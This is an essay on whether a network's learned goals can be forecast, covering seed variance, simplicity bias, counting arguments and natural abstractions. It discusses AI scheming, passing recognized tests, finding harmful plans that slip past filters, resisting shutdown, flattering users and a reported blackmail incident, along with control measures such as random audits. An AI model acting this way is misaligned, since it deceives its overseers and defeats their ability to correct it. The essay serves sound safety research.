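Knowing the training data and method might not be enough for a perfect forecast, because the random seed also affects what a network learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On ordinary test sentences, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

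The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to detect a shortcut, which is to assume that one sentence implies another if it contains all the other's words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", though the words are the same. Accuracy on examples like this ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the copies. But the copies did about equally well on most of the other kinds of sentence in the test. The seed mattered most where the training data didn't determine whether to use grammar or the shortcut.

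Later researchers found that the copies that used grammar and those that used the shortcut lie in separate basins, regions of low training error with higher error between them (*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, 2023). A forecaster would have to know which basin a run will end up in, and the ordinary test score doesn't reveal that.

More pre-training data reduces the problem but does not remove it. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained an image network on 300 million pictures and fine-tuned 30 copies of it. Pairs of copies disagreed on 25% of the ObjectNet photographs, about half the rate for networks trained only on ImageNet. In another test, the team trained ten copies of a network to detect eye disease. Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for images from the four camera types used in training, but their reliability differed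 on images from a fifth type.

Newer language models also vary with the random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each model on the same harmless data. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's score for harmful answers was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. But fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every case, so a forecaster could have predicted the direction of the change, though not its exact size.

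There is little evidence on how much the seed affects whole patterns of spillover. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that fine-tuning large models with many seeds is too expensive, and its own comparison used three. If two runs with different seeds have spillover matrices that correlate at r, a forecast based only on the training method and data can correlate with a single run at no more than about √r. An r of 0.64 would give a ceiling of 0.80. Hunter and colleagues used one seed per run, so their r is unknown. But their models differed in seed as well as in design and still agreed at 0.69, so chance cannot account for most of the spillover they measured.

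### Intuition and measurement

In Hunter and colleagues' study, the best forecasts came from measuring how a model behaves after a prompt or further training. Claude's judgment and the human trait correlations, which drew on background knowledge, reached at most about 0.35. Forecasts from activations and from rates of unsafe advice also rely on measurement, as do the latent policy gradients for maze agents and the activation distances for emergent misalignment. However, the measurement has to be relevant to the question. Forecasts based on measuring spillover in the opposite direction did worse than Claude's judgment, which used no measurements.

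Human intuition has been tested less directly. Claude learned from human text, but it may know more about fine-tuning than most people, or lack insights an experienced researcher would have. The correlations between human traits describe how people differ from one another, not what they would guess about a model. The experiment on economic choices and the survey taken before the insecure-code results are more direct evidence, and people's expectations were often wrong in both.

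Forecasts based on measurement usually require someone to train or test a similar model first. A developer of a new, larger model would have to rely on smaller ones. Hunter and colleagues' results give some support for doing so, since their matrices agreed fairly well between models with 9 billion and 120 billion parameters. But that forecast worked partly because all three models had learned from the same example answers, and a developer who changes the training data along with the model's size would lose that similarity.

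## Arguments from inductive bias to predictable goals

Developers can forecast some of a model's behaviour by measuring similar models, but nobody can measure a system far more capable than any that exists. Writers on AI safety therefore argue from general beliefs about inductive bias. Some conclude that such a system's goals will almost certainly be alien. Others expect different learners to learn the same concepts, or think that alien goals would be less dangerous than they sound.

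### Many drives that paint the same barn

In an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might learn to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner, though it would most likely end up with a mixture of many such drives. All of them lead to a red barn, so training on outward behaviour can't select among them. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's chatbots are friendly because their internal drives happen to balance in a way that produces friendliness, and that this balance will shift once a system is smarter or has more control over its surroundings. They expect a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) to pursue goals that look pointless to us and to cause human extinction as a side effect.

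This position claims both that nobody can foresee the goals and that the goals will be bad. The second claim needs its own support, because someone who knew nothing about a system's goals would have no grounds for calling them bad. Yudkowsky and Soares support it with a comparison to evolution and by arguing that a large number of goals fit any training data.

### Evolution as a precedent

Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, yet people mostly want other things, such as tasty food, friendship and love. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with squirrels. A squirrel that hid nuts because it wanted to pass on its genes would have to understand winter, hunger and mating. An instinct to hide nuts requires no such understanding, so it evolved first. They expect training to work the same way, by strengthening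 whichever mechanism most easily improves behaviour at the time. The mismatch between what was selected for and what is wanted may matter only later. As Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking, a taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat well, but it stopped doing so once people invented foods such as Oreos.

Critics reply that training differs from evolution in ways that help developers. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) points out that natural selection could not have made people want genetic fitness itself, because nobody had that concept until recently. A language model learns what "helpful" and "honest" mean during pre-training, before anyone trains it to be either.

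Another reply is that evolution does not train people directly. Genes build a reward system, and each person learns from its rewards over a lifetime. Someone who tries ice cream, enjoys it and seeks out more has learned what their reward system reinforced, so nothing has misgeneralized. AI developers choose the data and rewards and can correct problems as they appear, which makes training look more like selective breeding. But breeders might still lose control of animals much cleverer than themselves.

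Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that developers also reward stand-ins for what they want. The goals "do what is genuinely helpful" and "do what makes people say you're helpful" fit the same training data, and Yudkowsky and Soares blame this ambiguity for chatbots that flatter their users. Both goals use concepts found in human text, so a model that learns the right concept early may still pursue the wrong goal.

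*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book relies on analogies instead of evidence. Human evolution does show that a selection process can produce capable agents with goals other than the one it selected for, and the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are a small example from reinforcement learning. But one species can't show how often this happens. The resulting drives also weren't arbitrary. Our ancestors could detect sweetness, which usually came with nutrition. An observer who knew what early humans could sense might have guessed some of their drives, but probably wouldn't have predicted the invention of ice cream.

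### Counting possible goals

A counting argument is an inference that an outcome is likely because it could happen in many ways. Carlsmith discussed one in an earlier report on scheming, where an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. Good behaviour would serve almost any long-term goal a schemer might have, while a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.

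Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network trained on 992 problems in adding two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so

functions that fit the training data = 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

This number has about 430 million digits, and almost none of the functions gets even half of the other problems right. Networks trained on such problems still generalize, even though they can represent the bad functions too. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on everything else. These networks scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%, while ordinary training reached 98.5%. The weights of the failing networks were often close to those of the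 successful one.

Belrose and Pope blame the assumption that every possibility is equally likely. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. Picking both ends at random on the circle gives a probability of 1/3. Picking a random point on a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2. Picking the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. The share of goals that are safe likewise depends on how one divides up the possible goals.

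A commenter on that essay objected that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of possible goals under nearly every way of dividing them. The essay's author replied that most DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it no legs, yet evolution produced legs easily. What a process selects for can matter far more than the number of alternatives. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, while Belrose and Pope think it provides none.

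The argument can also do without equal probabilities. Let w be how strongly training favours each goal that fits the data:

P(unintended goal) = total w of unintended goals / total w of all goals

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 unintended goals have a w of 1 each. If the intended goal has a w of 10, the chance that the network learns an unintended goal is 99%. If the intended goal has a w of 4,000, the chance is 20%. The chance depends on both the number of goals and their values of w, which are the network's inductive bias.

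Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay defended a version of the counting argument that counts settings of a network's weights instead of functions. More settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, because the simple function leaves some weights free to take any value. This version therefore correctly predicts that networks will learn addition. The commenters argue that it still predicts unintended goals, since a schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was. But their argument applies only to a system that already understands its training and can plan around it. It also requires some idea of which goals are simple for a network.

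### What is simple for a network

Harshay Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the boundary needed to separate two classes with it. A single cut is enough if one class always has low values and the other high values, but it takes four cuts if the classes alternate in five bands. When simple and complex features both predicted the label, networks relied only on the simplest one. They could do so even when the complex feature was the better predictor.

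The team found the same thing with pictures. They joined images of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, so that every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. Shuffling the digits after training reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles barely changed it.

Later work examined the order in which networks learn features. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) tested networks on artificial images that shared only simple statistics with real ones, such as average pixel values and the correlations between pairs of pixels. Networks classified these images well early in training but lost this ability as they came to depend on more complex patterns. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguished how well a feature predicts the label from how available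 it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it. Even networks with one hidden layer relied on available features more than those features' predictive value justified. This fits Wolff and Wolff's finding that networks follow whichever feature covers more of the picture.

A feature that is simple for a network may or may not be simple for a person. Someone sorting the joined pictures might well use the digit too. But the maze agents that looked for a line in the image's green channel used a feature that was simple only because of how computers store colour.

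Pre-training on human text should narrow this difference, since a model that has already learned the concept of honesty can use it without having to build it. Yet emergent misalignment was still not easy to foresee, even though the broad change seems to have been simpler for the model to learn than the narrow one. It is much easier to call a result simple after seeing it than to predict which result will be simple.

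Belrose and Pope also use inductive bias to argue against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it detects a subtle sign that scheming could succeed. This is a reason to think such a switch is less likely to arise by itself, but it doesn't guarantee that a network won't learn one. The insecure-code model that misbehaved only after a trigger had learned this kind of switch, though its training examples had taught it to.

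### Natural abstractions

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has suggested that a network's concepts might match ours even if it were not trained on human text. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world makes certain summaries of it widely useful, so many kinds of mind will learn them. *Natural Abstractions* (Jenner, Lang and Chan, 2023) illustrates this with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse gains nothing by tracking each of the cat's hairs, because their effects soon disappear in noise. The cat's position and direction affect much more of what happens next, so knowing them would be useful to almost any creature, whatever it wanted.

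Wentworth's mathematical version identifies these summaries with redundant information, which many parts of a system carry at once. For example, suppose we erase what is known about one atom in a spinning gear, then fill it in again at random in a way that fits the other atoms. Repeating this many times across the whole gear erases the details of each atom's heat vibration but preserves the speed of rotation, because the speed can always be worked out from the other atoms.

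For this to help predict goals, the natural concepts also have to be distinct. A mind could track a gear's speed and temperature separately, or it could track a weighted sum of the two, and each small change in the weights would give a slightly different concept. Wentworth claims that minds instead use a roughly discrete set of concepts. Jenner and colleagues mention Charlie Steiner's worry that there may be too many similar natural abstractions for the idea to help with alignment. For example, "being helpful" and "seeming helpful" might both be natural.

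Jenner and colleagues also argue that several key claims lack theoretical support, and that the theorems address what information an abstraction contains, not how a network represents that information. They describe the evidence as mixed. Image networks often develop similar features, but in a 2023 study by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, networks with the same design and the same order of training data learned different representations for a mathematical task. *Abstractions are not Natural* rejects the hypothesis for reasons similar to those in an earlier essay, which described natural abstractions as dependent on the observer.

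The comparisons of internal representations give the hypothesis only limited support. Image networks can share features that people can't see, so networks can become more like each other without becoming more like us.

### Honesty and schmonesty

Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI motivations will be somewhat alien, but he denies that this dooms us. He accepts that if a superintelligence optimized the whole future for slightly wrong values, the result could be nearly worthless. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and reject "rogue" options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Such an AI would use honesty to filter its own actions, refraining from any that are lies, instead of trying to minimize the number of lies in the world.

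He then imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. This AI is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation where it could do serious harm, and the difference leads it to seek power rather than merely act strangely. Two honest people may also disagree about far-fetched cases, yet we could trust either of them in most real ones.

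Carlsmith compares the filter to an image classifier, which can recognize cats in unfamiliar photographs although adversarial examples still fool it. He thinks recognizing cats needs less precision than producing the most cat-like image possible. The comparison is partly fair, but some photographs are much less familiar than others. Beery and colleagues' wildlife classifier made about twice as many errors at new camera sites as at familiar ones, even though the species were the same. Carlsmith himself says an AI capable of destroying the world would have to meet a radically higher standard than an image classifier.

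Carlsmith's main complaint is that nobody has shown that filters of this kind are fragile. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that motivations trained with current methods will not generalize perfectly, but he thinks they need to show that the failures would include a dangerous bid for power. Carlsmith has not shown that the filters will hold, either, and he expects the right strength to be hard to achieve. If the filters are too weak, the AI will override them when the stakes are high, and if they are too strong, it will be too cautious to be useful.

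### From perception to concepts

Even if networks perceive things much as people do, they may not reason about them in the same way. GPT-4's similarity judgments for mammals resembled people's, but it did not generalize from one mammal to all mammals as people do. Networks can also form concepts similar to people's without similar perception. Llama 3 matched many human similarity judgments using only text.

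This evidence favours Wentworth on everyday categories, which a model can apparently learn in more than one way, but it favours the sceptics on how a model will apply those categories to new cases. Results from image experiments are therefore weak evidence about an AI's goals, whichever side they seem to support.

### From knowing to caring

An AI can understand what people want without being motivated to do it. Carlsmith expects understanding and motivation to be related, because concepts learned early in training can shape motivations that form later. But in a companion essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he distinguishes the ability to extend human concepts well from the disposition to do so, and expects the disposition to be harder to achieve.

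The fine-tuning experiments support both parts of this view. The misaligned GPT-4o drew on concepts from human text, but the wrong ones. It probably understood good advice throughout, since a little more training realigned it. Wynn and colleagues' formula also showed that human-like similarity judgments don't give a model the right disposition.

Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that when AIs had deceived people or resisted shutdown, they had mostly done so for goals that people could recognize, such as finishing a task or preventing harm. Yudkowsky and Soares read similar incidents differently. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they argue that a helpful AI and one with odd drives would behave alike in typical cases, so the edge cases matter most. One of their examples is the blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. An edge case can show that an AI isn't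 simply helpful, but people also commit blackmail for familiar reasons. So far, this evidence favours Carlsmith's view that the goals are recognizable, and Yudkowsky and Soares's view that training doesn't reliably produce the intended ones.

### When a system searches for extreme cases

A filter that works on ordinary plans can fail once a system searches through many of them. Suppose a fraction p of all plans are harmful but pass the filter, and the system considers N independent plans. Then

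P(at least one harmful plan passes) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.1%, the chance is 0.1% for a single plan and 99.3% for 5,000 plans. This does no damage if the system picks among the approved plans at random. But if the harmful plans are also the most profitable, a system that looks for the highest profit will choose one. Writers on AI safety call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem. For example, an AI that is forbidden to lie might find a way to take over without technically lying. Carlsmith considers this one of the two biggest problems for his approach.

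Adversarial examples show that a network that agrees with people on ordinary inputs can disagree with them on inputs found by such a search. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares only in their claim that the system would depart from what people intended. Belrose and Pope give an example of a departure that would be useless instead of catastrophic. A hospital's AI generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Belrose and Pope see no reason for it to pick a plan to blackmail the hospital, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans and would not give such a plan an extreme score.

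This example is convincing for a system whose candidate plans and scores both come from a narrow subject. It is less convincing for an AI that pursues real outcomes over several years, because money, influence and continued operation help with most long-term aims. Carlsmith expects companies to want some AIs of this kind, so he also wants to limit the harmful options these AIs have.

### When a system recognizes a test

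All the behavioural evidence assumes that a system acts in tests as it would elsewhere, which would not be true of a schemer. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, another of Carlsmith's essays, treats scheming as a separate problem from ordinary generalization, because a schemer would be corrupting the evidence about how it will behave when the stakes are real.

Passing tests is weaker evidence of honesty if a schemer can recognize the tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model is a schemer, and that an honest model always passes. If a schemer fails 1% of tests, independently each time, then by Bayes' rule 300 passes lower the chance that the model is a schemer to about 0.5%. If a schemer recognizes every test and passes them all, the chance stays at 10% however many tests the model passes.

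Image classifiers and maze agents can't scheme, so the experiments on them don't show how likely scheming is. The trigger experiment shows that a language model's bad behaviour can escape testing, but not that a model would learn to hide it for its own ends. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They are far more confident than their evidence justifies, because rejecting one argument for scheming does not make scheming unlikely. Carlsmith is very worried about scheming, but he noted in 2025 that nobody had yet seen an AI reason that it should take over because its values were alien to ours.

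A human-like bias would not solve this problem, because people also behave differently when they know someone is watching. Examining a model's internal activity might help, since this may be harder for the model to disguise than its answers. However, a monitor built for one kind of misalignment may miss another.

### If the goals were human

Even if a network acquired human-like goals, people would still have trouble predicting them, because human goals vary. In He and colleagues' experiment, people tended to expect an AI to choose as they would. When people forecast this way, two people with different preferences will predict different choices, and at least one of them will be wrong.

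Human-like goals would not necessarily be safe, either. Carlsmith points out that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed, the closest human equivalents of shutting down an AI or changing its values. An AI that resisted both would be acting predictably and very much like a human, but not as its developers wanted. He also notes that standard arguments for the fragility of value would apply to small differences between people. If those arguments are right, giving one person unlimited power to optimize the world could be disastrous for everyone else.

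The evidence on this step therefore favours neither the view that a human-like AI would be safe nor the view that an alien one would be deadly. For example, an AI that readily accepted correction would be unlike most people, and that difference would make it much safer.

### Unknowable or not yet forecast

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a system's behaviour in training can't by itself reveal its goal, since more than one goal fits that behaviour. This is a limit in principle only for someone who has no other information. Once training ends, the network's weights determine what it will do with any input, apart from any randomness deliberately added to its choices, but nobody knows how to read most of this from the weights. Before training, the random seed also limits how accurate a forecast can be, though developers can train several copies with different seeds to see how much they differ.

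Belrose and Pope go further. They see goals as a way of describing patterns in behaviour, and deny that there is a hidden goal to discover. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is really aiming at flies or at small black dots, and thought natural selection could not settle it. Belrose and Pope answer that there need be no precise fact about this, as long as the frog behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. But a frog that snaps at any small black dot will also snap at a lead pellet, unlike one that snaps only at flies. Even if goals only describe behaviour, we still have to predict what the frog will do with a pellet, and we can't tell that from how it behaves in the pond. They acknowledge that it is still a major open question which patterns from training will dominate out of distribution.

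For small agents and current language models, poor forecasts are mostly a practical problem, and measurement has already improved those forecasts. More capable systems are harder to forecast because developers can't safely run the most important test, which is to give an AI a real chance to take over and see whether it does. Carlsmith suggests making the untested step smaller. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no harmful options, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it riskier work. They could also check a random sample of its real tasks, so that it could not tell which ones they would examine. Neither measure requires the AI to think like a person, but both require that people, or other AIs they trust, can judge whether its work is good.
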